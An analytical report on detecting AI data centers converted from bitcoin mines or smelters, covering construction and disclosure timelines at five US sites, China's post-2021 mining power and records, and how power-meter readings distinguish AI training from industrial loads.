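Five sites have dates good enough to compare: Core Scientific's campus at Denton, Texas; Galaxy Digital's Helios campus in West Texas; TeraWulf's Lake Mariner in New York; IREN's Childress campus in Texas; and Applied Digital's campus at Ellendale, North Dakota. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, is the tenant at Denton, Helios and Ellendale.

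### The dates at five sites

| Site | AI building work starts | AI customer made public | First AI capacity running or handed over | Detection lag, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denton | November 2024 | June to November 2024 | By May 31, 2025 | 5 months |
| Helios | By March 28, 2025 | November 2024, unnamed | April 2026 | About zero |
| Lake Mariner | October 2024 | December 2024 | July 2025 | 3 months |
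| Childress | June 2025 | November 2025 | August 2026 | 6 months |
| Ellendale | October 2023 | May 28, 2025 | October 27, 2025 | 19 months |

Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Ellendale ND* dates the start of construction to October 31, 2023, based on Applied Digital's account, and the first CoreWeave lease to May 28, 2025, based on a securities filing. Those dates are 575 days apart.

That figure overstates how long the site was hidden. Outsiders didn't know the tenant's name for 19 months, but Applied Digital was already promoting the building as a data center for high-performance computing, a broad industry term that includes AI. Similarly, at Lake Mariner and Childress, TeraWulf and IREN had described their AI plans to investors before they had a large customer. The true lags at these sites were probably close to zero.

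Core Scientific and Galaxy had a customer before construction began, while the other three started building before they had one. Denton's lag is a range because Core Scientific's contracts covered several sites. In MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, the chief executive describes a 16 MW deal with CoreWeave in Austin, followed by a series of twelve-year agreements for 500 MW. The company announced the first of these larger agreements in June 2024, and a state filing linked Denton to AI by November.

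Revenue usually starts a little after power arrives. Core Scientific calls capacity "energized" when it has power and billing is generally within 90 days, according to a call transcript from MarketBeat (2026). Denton's first 8 MW were billable by the end of May 2025, so their power probably arrived between early March and the end of May. In March 2026 the company had about 350 MW energized across its sites and was billing for close to 200 MW, so an observer who counted only AI revenue would have missed about 150 MW that already had power.

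TeraWulf (2025) told investors that its first AI revenue at Lake Mariner came in July 2025, from a small building called WULF Den. Galaxy's AI revenue began when the first data hall was handed over in April 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Galaxy Targets Full 133 MW CoreWeave Delivery at Helios* (2026). The Ellendale and Childress leases are very unlikely to have produced revenue before the handovers in the table.

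### What outsiders would have seen without the announcements

The first sign of the Denton conversion was a building record. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* dates the conversion from November 2024, when the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation had a project on file to turn Core Scientific's mining buildings into AI data centers. Texas requires owners to register larger building projects so that the state can check them for disabled access. Private companies must register too, so this register is more useful than securities filings for finding their conversions.

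The register can also list projects before work starts. It includes a $110 million interior fit-out of an existing Denton building, due to start on September 1, 2026, and Epoch AI had the project on its page by August 24. Outsiders still have to know which entries to read, and they depend on a project description written by the owner.

Helios would have been harder to spot. Data Center Dynamics reports that by the earnings call on March 28, 2025, Galaxy had begun the "selective demolition" of a 126,000-square-foot shell, which is work that happens mostly indoors. Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios* then has the following sequence from satellite images and other records:

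- By May 31, 2025, Galaxy had cleared land for more buildings.
- By August 27, pads for backup generators and steel frames for chillers were visible.
- By April 4, 2026, the first building looked substantially complete.

Cleared land beside a bitcoin mine could mean a bigger bitcoin mine. The generator pads and chiller frames are much better evidence, because miners rarely buy backup power. Counting from the call, when demolition was already under way, to those August images gives

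3 + 30 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 27 = 152 days.

So if Galaxy had said nothing, an observer watching Helios would have needed at least five months of building work to recognize the conversion. That would have been at least nine to ten months after the November agreement, and about seven months before the first hall opened. Epoch AI notes that the August equipment was "similar to the 3D renderings", so the company's drawings helped with the identification. An observer who had never seen them might have needed longer.

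Developers put new AI halls next to working mines at Lake Mariner, Ellendale and Childress, so the first visible sign in an image would have been bare ground or an ordinary building frame. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* reports land clearing for the first AI building from October 2024, two to three months before TeraWulf reached its deal with the tenant, Core42, in December. At Ellendale, the mine is about 0.2 miles from the AI buildings, according to Baxtel's trade database entry *Applied Digital*.

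Grid records would not have revealed the first AI building at Childress. Baxtel's *IREN* reports that IREN signed its connection agreement in January 2022 and switched on its 345-kilovolt substation in April 2023, both while the site was a bitcoin mine. Construction of the first AI building, Horizon 1, began more than two years later, according to Baxtel, so a search for new substations in 2025 would have missed this one.

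Electricity use during conversion varied by site. Galaxy planned to stop mining at Helios in the second quarter of 2025 and handed over its first AI hall in April 2026, so the campus probably drew very little power for nine months to a year. Anyone with local load data could have seen that large drop, but a miner going bankrupt would have caused the same one. At Lake Mariner, mining continued. The site had 245 MW of mining capacity and 22.5 MW of AI capacity at the end of September 2025, according to TeraWulf (2025). AI was 8% of the total, so the load of the whole campus would have looked like that of a growing mine.

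A mine conversion also leaves no gap in supply like the missing metal from a converted smelter. The Bitcoin network adjusts the difficulty of mining about every two weeks to keep the supply of new coins steady, so when one miner quits, the others earn its share. The loss appears only in the miner's own accounts, which are hard to interpret. Quartr's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Q4 2024 earnings summary* reports that the company earned 974 bitcoin in the last quarter of 2024, down from 3,042 a year earlier. But the network had halved the reward for each block in April, which alone would have cut the total to about 1,500, and Core Scientific could have lost the rest by falling behind its competitors rather than by converting mines.

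### Why miners can't just swap the machines

None of the five companies swapped its bitcoin machines for AI servers and left the buildings alone, which would have been a much bigger worry. Core Scientific and Galaxy reused some old shells but rebuilt the insides, and the other three built new halls.

Backup is one reason. If a bitcoin mine loses power for an hour, its owner loses an hour of income, and some miners earn money by switching off when the grid is short of power. After an outage, a customer training an AI model on thousands of linked chips may have to restart from the last saved copy. Galaxy promised CoreWeave a "Tier 3 N+1" building, according to Galaxy Digital's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Earnings Call* (2025). Tier 3 is an industry grade for buildings where staff can take any piece of power or cooling equipment out of service without stopping the computers. N+1 means one unit more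 than the load needs, so a hall that needs ten pumps gets eleven.

Cooling is the bigger change. Most mining sheds are metal buildings where fans pull outside air past machines that use a few kilowatts each. This airflow can't cool AI racks, so Galaxy had to install pipes, pumps and outdoor heat exchangers for liquid cooling. Liquid-cooled racks also weigh over a tonne and need clean rooms and strong floors.

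Bitcoin mines need very little fiber because mining machines exchange only small amounts of data with the rest of the network. AI customers move large datasets and model files, and they usually want two cables on separate routes so that damage to one doesn't disconnect them.

All this costs far more than a mine. Galaxy expected to spend $11 to $13 million per megawatt of computing power, or about $1.5 to $1.7 billion for the 133 MW first phase. That is $7.3 to $8.7 million for each of the 200 MW the phase takes from the grid, excluding the chips, which CoreWeave buys.

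The closest comparison for mining is Galaxy's purchase of the Helios campus from Argo Blockchain for about $65 million in late 2022. The Block's *Galaxy delivers 133 MW of critical IT load to CoreWeave* (2026) gives the mine's size as 180 MW, so Galaxy paid about $360,000 per megawatt. Argo was selling to avoid bankruptcy, so a new mine would have cost more. Even at three times that price, it would have cost about an eighth as much per megawatt as the AI hall.

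Reusing a shell can save some of this money. The Denton fit-out should add 20 MW of computing for $110 million, or $5.5 million per megawatt, about half Galaxy's figure. The two figures may cover different equipment, so the real saving could be smaller.

A conversion on this scale involves months of building work and large orders for generators and coolers. These signs help observers more than the old grid connection hinders them, at least when someone is already watching the site.

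The extra cooling also reduces the number of chips an old grid connection can support. Galaxy designs for an overhead factor of 1.5 on the hottest days, so 200 MW from the grid runs only 133 MW of computers. Epoch AI estimates that the finished hall holds about 160,000 H100-equivalents. The figure of 0.67 kW of grid power per H100-equivalent, worked out from Nvidia's racks and the Hawesville plans, would give almost 300,000. That figure assumed the lowest plausible power per chip and better cooling, so estimates based on it could be nearly double the real number for a site like Helios.

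### Why Helios needed a new grid study

Helios was already connected to the grid, and its first AI hall needed only about 20 MW more than the old mine. ERCOT's threshold for a study is 75 MW, so if Galaxy had stopped after that hall, the rules alone would have given no one a reason to look at the site.

By March 2025 the campus had ERCOT's approval for 800 MW, and Galaxy had a further 1.7 GW in various stages of load study. Galaxy Digital's *Galaxy Completes ERCOT Interconnection Studies and Secures Approval for Additional 830 Megawatts* (2026) reports that ERCOT approved the first 830 MW of that. Because this addition was eleven times the threshold, it had to go through a Large Load Interconnection Study, as a new customer's load would.

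Wind Energy Transmission Texas, which will provide the connection, arranged the studies, and Galaxy signed a new service agreement with the utility AEP Texas. The approval raised the total to 1.63 GW.

At Helios the additions matter more than the inherited connection. CoreWeave has leased the first 800 MW in three phases, and three quarters of its computing power there will come after the first. Galaxy Digital's *Galaxy Completes Phase I of Its Helios Data Center Campus* (2026) calls the second phase "greenfield", meaning new construction on open land. The campus has grown from 160 acres to more than 2,200.

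Outsiders may have learned less from the early approval than its size suggests. Introl's *Galaxy's Helios Campus Hits 1.6GW* (2026), a contractor's blog post, dates the 800 MW approval to the second quarter of 2024, months before Galaxy had an AI customer. Introl is a weak source, since it also claims that CoreWeave is taking the whole 1.6 GW, which Galaxy's own figures contradict. But if the date is right, an outsider who learned of the application would have seen a bitcoin miner asking for more power.

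Denton has stayed closer to its old power supply. Epoch AI puts its computers at 262 MW, while ERCOT counts 297 MW of existing load there. That would leave only 35 MW for cooling and other losses, an overhead factor of 1.13, which seems too low for a Texas summer. Core Scientific probably needs some of the extra power it has won approval for since 2024, so even a conversion that mostly reuses its connection can add new load.

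### When the first Helios hall started running

Everyone who follows the industry knew what Helios was by 2025, yet the published dates for its first AI hall are months apart.

| Date for the first hall | Who gives it | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Galaxy | Handover of the first data hall inside the building |
| Early July 2026 | Galaxy, as SynMax reports it | The whole first phase online |
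| July 31, 2026 | SynMax, from a drone | Cooling equipment giving off heat |
| August 30, 2026 | Epoch AI, estimated | Full capacity, with time allowed for installing chips |
| Early October 2026 | SynMax's satellite-based model | Building complete and near operation |
| November 30, 2026 | The IIR Energy database | Planned start |

Some of the gaps come from differing definitions. A landlord counts a hall as delivered when the power and cooling work, but the tenant may then need weeks to install and test the servers. Epoch AI judged from a June 17 image that the building was probably ready, but did not call it operational because it could see minor construction in the yard.

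The two latest dates for when the hall would start running were wrong. SynMax's *Drone Imagery Confirms Helios 1 DC01 at Afton Is Operational* (2026) attributes the error in the company's model to the site's history. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, scores a site by how much it changes from week to week and compares the result with an average data center. Helios started with existing structures and a power connection, so there was less change to measure, and by May and June the hall already looked finished. The company then flew a thermal camera over the site and found the fan decks hot.

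SynMax sells drone flights, and it already knew where to send the drone. But the case supports one part of the worry about reused power, because an automated search tuned to ordinary construction did worse on a converted site. IIR Energy's entry was still four months behind when SynMax flew, even though Galaxy had announced the handover.

Reusing a bitcoin mine saved Galaxy time in the grid queue, but it didn't make construction quick. About 15 months passed between the CoreWeave lease and the end of the first phase, longer than the six to twelve months that Powell and colleagues found for designing and building a data center.

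### Why listed miners are a poor guide to silent owners

All five owners had strong financial reasons to publicize their conversions. Galaxy's entire mining business brought in about $95 million in 2024, and Galaxy expected its first CoreWeave lease to earn about $240 million in its first full year. On April 23, 2025, Galaxy announced that CoreWeave had exercised an option on a second phase (Galaxy Digital, *Galaxy Announces Commitment with CoreWeave*, 2025). Galaxy's shares rose as much as 8% that day, CoinDesk (2025) reported. Core Scientific expected its CoreWeave contracts to bring in $725 million a year, while the whole company had earned just over $500 million in 2024.

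Lenders, like shareholders, give miners a reason to name their tenants. A miner can rarely fund a billion-dollar building from its own cash, and it is hard to sell bonds backed by a contract with a secret tenant. In April 2026 a Core Scientific subsidiary priced $3.3 billion of notes backed by its CoreWeave contracts, according to The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Reveals $232M Texas Acquisition* (2026). Galaxy also borrowed to pay for its retrofit, in a deal described by its law firm, Husch Blackwell.

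The miners also had something scarce to advertise. Brett Knoblauch, an analyst quoted by Fortune (2025), called them "the only place where you can get power and size." A miner still looking for a tenant has good reason to publicize a building and its power capacity before anyone has leased it.

An owner who already has the money, the chips and a use for them has none of these motives. The short lags in the table are therefore almost no evidence of how long such an owner could go unnoticed, and they come from only five companies.

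The best check would be a conversion by a private company that said little about it, dated from records released later, but no well-documented case has turned up. Data Center Dynamics lists other miners that have moved into AI, including Hive, Northern Data, Mawson and Crusoe. Crusoe was privately held, but it doesn't provide such a case because it sold its mining business and became known for building data centers such as the one at Abilene. Epoch AI's records can't fill the gap either. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers find sites through announcements, news, databases and social media, then follow construction with satellite images, so they would find a silent conversion only after it appeared in one of those sources.

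Some records would still exist for a private owner in Texas, such as the building register and the state comptroller's public list of data centers that qualify for a sales tax exemption. In *The Machine That Builds the Machine*, infrastructureresearch found an entry for Galaxy Helios II LLC on that list. Epoch AI puts the total cost of the first Helios hall and its chips at $5 billion, so the equipment inside the building probably cost more than $3 billion, and the 6.25% state sales tax on it would be about $200 million. A private company would have to want secrecy very badly to give up that saving, but a state-owned company would have no such saving to lose in a country where the tax office and the mine answer to the same government.

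## China's idle mining power after the 2021 ban

The American miners advertised their conversions because they needed tenants and lenders. China once had far more bitcoin mining than the United States, but the government banned it in mid-2021, before AI companies had much use for the power. In the podcast where he made his smelter remark, Patel also said that "at one point at least" an estimated 10 GW of bitcoin mining operated around the Three Gorges Dam. He inferred that China could build a gigawatt data center there or in many other places in about six months. AI developers could reuse the miners' power connections if those still exist.

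### How much power the miners used

Estimates of Chinese mining start from hashrate, the number of guesses per second that mining machines make as they compete for new coins. The whole network's hashrate is easy to work out. To divide it between countries, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asks mining pools (groups of miners who combine their machines and share the earnings) where their members connect from. The pools that cooperate cover only about 32% to 38% of the world's hashrate.

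*New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) put China's share of bitcoin mining at 75.5% in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021. By these estimates, the decline began before the ban.

Mellor (2021), in *Is China’s Bitcoin crackdown cutting mining’s emissions—or shifting them somewhere else?*, wrote that China mined around two-thirds of the world's bitcoin in 2020 and put the electricity used at about 86 TWh, an average of 9.8 GW over a year.

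That seems high for China alone. Cambridge's figures imply a world hashrate of about 149 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second in January 2021. If the machines of the time used about 55 joules per trillion guesses, which is an assumption, the whole network drew

149 million × 55 joules per second ≈ 8.2 GW.

China's share, between 46% and two-thirds, would have been 3.8 to 5.5 GW, so the 86 TWh figure may be closer to the world's total than to China's.

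Much of this load moved every year. Miners ran their machines in Xinjiang, in the far northwest, during the dry season, mainly on coal power, then shipped them to Sichuan, in the southwest, for cheap hydropower in the wet season. The table applies the 2020 shares that Rauchs reported to a national total of 5 GW and to Mellor's higher figure.

| Province | Share of Chinese mining, start of wet season | Share at the seasonal extreme | Load if China used 5 GW | Load if China used 9.8 GW |
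|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sichuan | 14.9% | 61.1% | 0.7 GW, rising to 3.1 GW | 1.5 GW, rising to 6.0 GW |
| Xinjiang | 55.1% | 9.6% | 2.8 GW, falling to 0.5 GW | 5.4 GW, falling to 0.9 GW |

The two provinces' peak loads add up to 116% of the national load. China therefore had more grid connections for mining than its miners ever used at once, and many stood idle for part of each year even before the ban.

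Neither column supports 10 GW around the Three Gorges Dam. The dam is in Hubei, several hundred kilometers downstream from Sichuan's mountain rivers. BeInCrypto's *Cambridge Uni Study Shines Light on Chinese Bitcoin Mining Distribution* lists Xinjiang with 35.76% of the hashrate, Sichuan with 9.66%, Inner Mongolia with 8.07%, Yunnan with 5.42% and Beijing with 1.73%. These must be shares of the world total, because China had 65.08%. That leaves about 4.4%, or a few hundred megawatts, for all other provinces, including Hubei.

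The provincial figures are rough. CoinDesk's *Cambridge University Releases New Tool for Tracking Global Bitcoin Mining Power* noted that the asset manager CoinShares usually ranked Sichuan first, and that Cambridge's data began at the start of Sichuan's dry season. Cambridge had also found so many misleading connections in Zhejiang that it spread that province's hashrate among the other provinces. But no adjustment for these problems would put 10 GW in Hubei.

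Patel spoke loosely, and when the host asked how spread out the 10 GW was, he described a whole region with coal, nuclear, wind and solar power as well as the dam. If he meant all of southwestern China in the rainy season, the true figure was probably 3 to 6 GW. That is still more than any AI campus uses, but it was spread among many mines across an area larger than California.

### Where the machines and the power went

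The ban removed the machines quickly. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the global hashrate fell to a low of about 57 exahashes per second on June 27, 2021. By December 21 it had recovered to about 194 as miners restarted abroad. Kazakhstan's share rose from 8.2% in April to 18.1% in August, until power cuts there stopped the growth. The American share reached 35.4%.

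In the Cambridge data, China's reported hashrate was zero in July and August 2021, then 30.47 exahashes per second in September, 22% of the world's total. The center considered it unlikely that anyone could build that much hidden mining in a month. It thought many miners had never stopped, and had made their machines appear to be in other countries until they felt safe enough to use Chinese servers again. At 55 joules per trillion guesses, the September hashrate would require about 1.7 GW.

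If that explanation is right, private miners hid something like a gigawatt from the best public dataset for two months. The dataset relied on connections that the miners could disguise, so it failed as soon as they had a reason to do so. The load was probably spread across many small sites, some of them off the grid, so this is a poor precedent for hiding one large site.

Mining in China has continued. Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor, also publishes country estimates. Its estimates combine pool data with machine sales and the use of its software, according to *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), so they aren't strictly comparable with Cambridge's.

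| Date | China's share of world hashrate | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Rauchs |
| April 2021 | 46% | Rauchs |
| July and August 2021 | Zero reported | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* |

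China's latest share of bitcoin mining is about 115 exahashes per second, down 8% in a year, which Philpot attributes to enforcement in Xinjiang. Newer machines use perhaps 20 to 25 joules per trillion guesses, so this mining draws roughly 2 to 3 GW, about half of what China's miners drew before the ban. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reports that no public data breaks down current mining by province, though suppliers of mining machines keep mentioning Xinjiang. A miner there told Reuters, in a story carried by LexisNexis, that much of the region's energy can't be sent elsewhere.

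The electricity that the other miners gave up is harder to trace. In June 2021 Sichuan's authorities told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines. The dams kept generating, and the power presumably went to other customers, though in the wettest weeks some water may have been spilled instead. In August 2022 a drought left Sichuan so short of hydropower that it closed factories across most of the province. This suggests that the miners had used a surplus that existed only in some months and years, rather than a supply that stayed in reserve after they left.

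### Why nobody has confirmed a mine that became an AI site

A light search found no named Chinese bitcoin mine confirmed to have become an AI data center. This is weak evidence that no conversions exist, partly because a miner who had defied the ban would have good reason not to advertise. The only documented reuse is of data center capacity for mining. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025), citing Reuters, lists surplus data center capacity among the factors that drew miners back.

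There are also practical reasons to expect few conversions. A hydropower mine that ran from May to October can't support a data center, whose owner has to pay for the chips all year, unless the grid can supply it in winter. The mines were mostly sheds, which an AI developer would have to replace, as the American miners did. Most also closed more than a year before ChatGPT set off the rush for AI chips, so owners had time to remove transformers and utilities had time to promise the power to other customers.

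Thin fiber is a weaker obstacle than it first seems. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, an analysis of China's data center strategy for an Estonian think tank, gives the rent of a private line carrying 1 gigabit per second as about 160,000 yuan a month, which can be 75% of the cost of some computing jobs. But a training run needs most of its data only once. Sixty terabytes, about the size of a text collection used to train a large model, would take

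60 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 480,000 seconds,

or five and a half days. A remote site could therefore train models on a modest line. Serving millions of users from there would be much harder.

State policy probably matters more than any of this. In February 2022 the government launched Eastern Data, Western Compute, a program that directs new data centers to eight hub regions. The hubs cover Sichuan and Inner Mongolia, but the original plan left out Xinjiang and Yunnan, two of the four biggest mining provinces. Sichuan's designated cluster, Tianfu, is near the provincial capital and far from the mountain dams. Hanso lists 29 companies, banks and laboratories involved in the hubs, and none is a bitcoin miner.

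The hubs also have empty space already suited to computers. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association that found only 34% to 41% of racks in use at three western clusters. For anyone worried about reused power, these partly empty halls deserve more attention than the old mines, because an operator could fill them with AI chips without constructing a building or, if the grid connection was sized for full halls, requesting more power. Inspectors would at least know where to look, because the halls are already publicly listed as data centers.

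### How outsiders found the AI sites in Xinjiang and Qinghai

Foreign researchers have found many Chinese AI projects by reading Chinese documents. In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* reported on investment approvals, tenders and company filings for about three dozen planned data centers in the western deserts. Invezz's *China's AI gamble* (2025) places them in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai, with the largest in Yiwu County, on the edge of the Gobi Desert.

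3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that about 80,500 of the chips would go to the Yiwu compound. If they were all H100s, the site would need about 125 MW. The documents show that one company, Nyocor, planned to install 625 servers with 5,000 H100s, starting with 250 servers.

Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* dates the approvals to the last quarter of 2024 and reports that Bloomberg confirmed a construction site outside Yiwu. The project was still under construction when the article was published, about six to nine months after the approvals, which is a long time compared with the American miners.

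The Decoder notes that the project documents don't show how the operators would obtain processors that the United States had banned from sale to China. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that American officials doubted the operators could get so many. An approval is good evidence that somebody intends to build, but weak evidence of what will run there.

*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) covers the whole country. It was published by Strider, a commercial intelligence firm, and SCSP, an American policy group that wants the United States to compete harder with China. They searched for facilities that Chinese sources call "intelligence computing centers" or "supercomputing centers", or describe as running work such as machine learning. They found 207 Chinese-owned sites announced before March 2025, including two outside China. Of the 207, 106 were operating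 at least in part.

The sites were small on average. Strider and SCSP found published capacity for 94 of the operating sites, totaling about 350,000 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). That is equivalent to about 350,000 H100s, or 3,700 per site. An average site would draw under 6 MW with H100s, and more with less efficient Chinese chips. The petaflop total is uncertain because the sources often don't state the numerical precision, which can change the figure by a factor of two.

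Scher and Thiergart thought a government could hide a training run by splitting it among sites of about six megawatts. Yet Strider and SCSP found dozens of sites around that size because their owners had announced them. Hanso describes a similar one in Shuanghe, near Xinjiang's border with Kazakhstan, and gives its budget (2.3 billion yuan), floor area (12,000 square meters) and planned capacity (5,000 petaflops). Local governments have reason to publish such figures, since they compete for investment and report progress on national targets. Lian (2026), in a newspaper on the website of China's statistics bureau, boasts that the city of Hohhot has passed 125,000 petaflops, 96% of it for AI.

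Strider and SCSP's count of 207 may be incomplete. A Chinese government-affiliated analyst counted more than 250 AI computing centers built or under construction by mid-2024, though the two counts may have used different definitions. More importantly, both investigations started from projects that somebody had described as data centers. A smelter whose owner called its new computers a "technical upgrade" in every document wouldn't match the search terms.

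Outside observers can also lose access to Chinese sources. In 2023 several Chinese data providers restricted foreign customers' view of company records, and the government can stop publishing any document that becomes embarrassing.

### Would a smelter leave a paper trail?

There is no documented Chinese smelter conversion to test this on, so what follows is inference from how the records normally work.

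How much a company would have to disclose depends on its ownership. China Hongqiao is listed in Hong Kong and reports its output to shareholders. A 2 GW smelter makes about 1.25 million tonnes of aluminum a year, roughly a fifth of Hongqiao's capacity, so the company couldn't switch one to AI without explaining the lost sales or reporting false ones. Chalco, the big state-owned producer, also has listed shares. Xinfa and East Hope, two other very large producers, are private and unlisted, and have to disclose much less.

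Production quotas are a bigger problem for Patel's scenario. Since 2017 China has capped its smelting capacity at about 45 million tonnes a year, and output is already close to the cap. To build a smelter, a company has to take over the quota of one that closes, and provincial governments publish notices naming both plants. Ten new mills to replace a converted smelter would need its quota, and the notice would list the old plant as closed. Anyone who read it would ask why a closed smelter was still using 2 GW. Beijing could waive the rule or keep the notice secret, but a quiet exemption for millions of tonnes would surprise competitors who have paid for quotas.

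A conversion should also need an energy review. China requires one for construction projects, including renovations, that will use more than 5 million kilowatt-hours a year, a steady load of less than 0.6 MW. ERCOT's 75 MW threshold is more than a hundred times higher. The Chinese review applies even if a project needs no new grid capacity, so on paper it would cover a same-size conversion that Texas would let through. Officials might not publish the result, though.

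Provincial electricity statistics are less useful. They separate heavy industry from services, and data centers normally count as services, so an honestly reported conversion would move 17.5 TWh a year from one category to the other. That shift would be obvious in Qinghai, which uses around 100 TWh a year, but much easier to miss in Shandong, where it would be about 2% of the roughly 800 TWh used. The figures also depend on what the plant reports. Hongqiao's parent group has long run its own power plants and local grid in Shandong, so even the national grid company might not have an independent meter reading for a smelter there.

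A commercial conversion in China would probably leave several public records, as the Yiwu project did, and foreign researchers who read Chinese would have a good chance of finding at least one within a year. If the central government ordered a secret conversion, it could falsify the quota notices, energy reviews and statistics, but it would have to keep them consistent with each other and with the monthly smelter surveys of private firms, whose business depends on knowing which plants are running. Aluminum traders would notice a million-tonne drop in output sooner than a treaty inspector would.

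## Whether the meter can tell AI training from metal production

Dylan Patel said he didn't know whether outsiders could tell that a Chinese smelter had switched to AI. About nine months later, in June 2025, he co-wrote an article that suggests one way to tell. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) describes AI training as a load that moves between full power and nearly idle "in fractions of a second", which a working smelter's load doesn't do.

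Grid Status, however, expects OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, to draw fairly flat power. Both descriptions can be right, because Grid Status looks at regional totals over hours. A meter's ability to tell AI training from aluminum production depends mostly on how often it takes a reading.

### How each kind of site draws power

A potline needs a steady current to separate the metal and keep the cells hot, so the Hawesville smelter's average draw was 98% of its peak. The biggest routine disturbance is an "anode effect", in which a film of gas forms under a cell's carbon anodes and the cell's voltage jumps from about 4.3 volts to perhaps 30. At 170,000 amperes, that adds about 4 MW for a minute or so, or 1% of a 400 MW smelter's load. Some smelters agree to reduce their current for an hour when the grid is short of power, but the cells start to freeze if the current stops for many hours.

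An arc furnace is far less steady. The example mill described earlier draws about 103 MW for 35 minutes while it melts a batch, then very little for 15 minutes. During the melt, the arc keeps jumping as the scrap collapses, so the power can change by tens of megawatts from one second to the next. These swings change the local voltage and can make lamps flicker. Arc furnaces are not stable loads, although Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues list "electrical steel manufacturing" among the loads that usually are.

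Bitcoin machines work independently at a constant rate, so a mine's power draw is almost flat until the owner shuts the mine down for a few hours because electricity is expensive. A mine can cut nearly all of its load within minutes and restart without damage.

In AI training, thousands of chips work in step. Each processes its share of the data at close to full power, then draws less while the chips combine their results, and the cycle repeats. Power also drops when the job saves a checkpoint (a copy of the model to restart from), when a machine fails, and when the run ends.

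The power used for AI serving, which means answering users' requests, has no common rhythm. *Comparison of Open-Source PSCAD EMT Models for Large-Scale AI Data Centers* (2026) describes it as rising and falling with requests of varying length and complexity. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, chips run at maximum power while processing a prompt and often at less than half that while generating the answer. With many users these swings partly cancel out, although Ontiveros and colleagues expect serving to look more like training as companies spread each model over more linked servers.

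| Site | Second to second | Over minutes and hours | Over days and weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potline | Steady to about 1% | Occasional agreed cuts | Steady |
| Arc furnace | Random swings of tens of megawatts | On for about 35 minutes, off for about 15 | Stops for maintenance |
| Bitcoin mine | Steady | Off for a few hours at high prices | Steady |
| AI training | Regular cycle, often about once a second | Dips when the job fails or restarts | High for weeks, then a drop |
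| AI serving | Irregular, partly cancelling | Follows users' requests | Daily and weekly rhythm |

The rows for the three older industries give typical engineering values. For AI training there are published measurements.

### How large the AI swings are

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, includes about 200 seconds of power readings from a large training job on H100 chips. The chips' power fell from near its rated maximum to near idle when they stopped computing to exchange results. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, so each cycle took between a third of a second and five seconds. According to the paper, the resulting swings reach tens or hundreds of megawatts for the largest jobs. But the readings show only chip power, on a relative scale, and the chips account for only a little more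 than half of a server's power budget.

*EasyRider* (2026), a paper about rack power supplies, gives the H100's drop as about 80% within milliseconds. This allows a rough check on Meta, which trained its Llama 3 models on a cluster of 24,000 H100s with about 30 MW of computing capacity. Meta reported instant fluctuations "on the order of tens of megawatts". An H100 uses about 700 watts, so if all 24,000 dropped by 80% together, the cluster's power would fall by

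24,000 × 700 W × 0.8 ≈ 13 MW.

That is at the low end of "tens of megawatts". A whole job starting or stopping could change the load by up to 30 MW, and Meta's description includes those events.

Google showed a similar contrast in a 2025 conference talk. In its chart, as reproduced by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, power fluctuates by about 1.5 MW at an ordinary cloud data center and about 15 MW at an AI data center. Their article calls this a 15-fold difference, but it is tenfold. An observer would also need to know each building's total load, since 15 MW is half the load of a 30 MW hall but 3% of Hawesville's. Google Cloud has separately described the power fluctuations in its machine-learning systems as "unprecedented".

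The swings are also unusually fast. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) reports changes of up to 193.7 MW per second in a trace derived from an H100 training job. That is about 11,600 MW per minute, whereas Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give 5 to 50 MW per minute for a fossil-fuel generator. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports that the high-power part of each cycle can contain faster ripples of 5 to 30 Hz.

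These measurements come mostly from inside data centers, but the pattern also reaches the grid. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz. Equipment that operators install to protect the grid from these swings also weakens the signal.

### What a bill, an interval meter and a fast recorder can show

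A large customer's monthly bill lists its energy use and peak demand, which together give its load factor, the ratio of average to peak demand. In a month without long stoppages, the example steel mill, which averages 72 MW and peaks at 103 MW, would have a load factor of about 70%. In the same conditions, a potline, a bitcoin mine that rarely switches off, or a busy training site would exceed 90%. A bill can therefore help identify a steel mill, but it can't distinguish between the other three.

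Interval meters are better, and many large customers have one that records energy use every 15 minutes. Choukse and colleagues write that utilities compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. These intervals are still much too long to show the training cycle. Suppose a hypothetical training site repeatedly draws 400 MW for 0.6 seconds and then 280 MW for 0.4 seconds. Every 15-minute reading would show the same average of 352 MW.

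Average power: 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 280 = 352 MW

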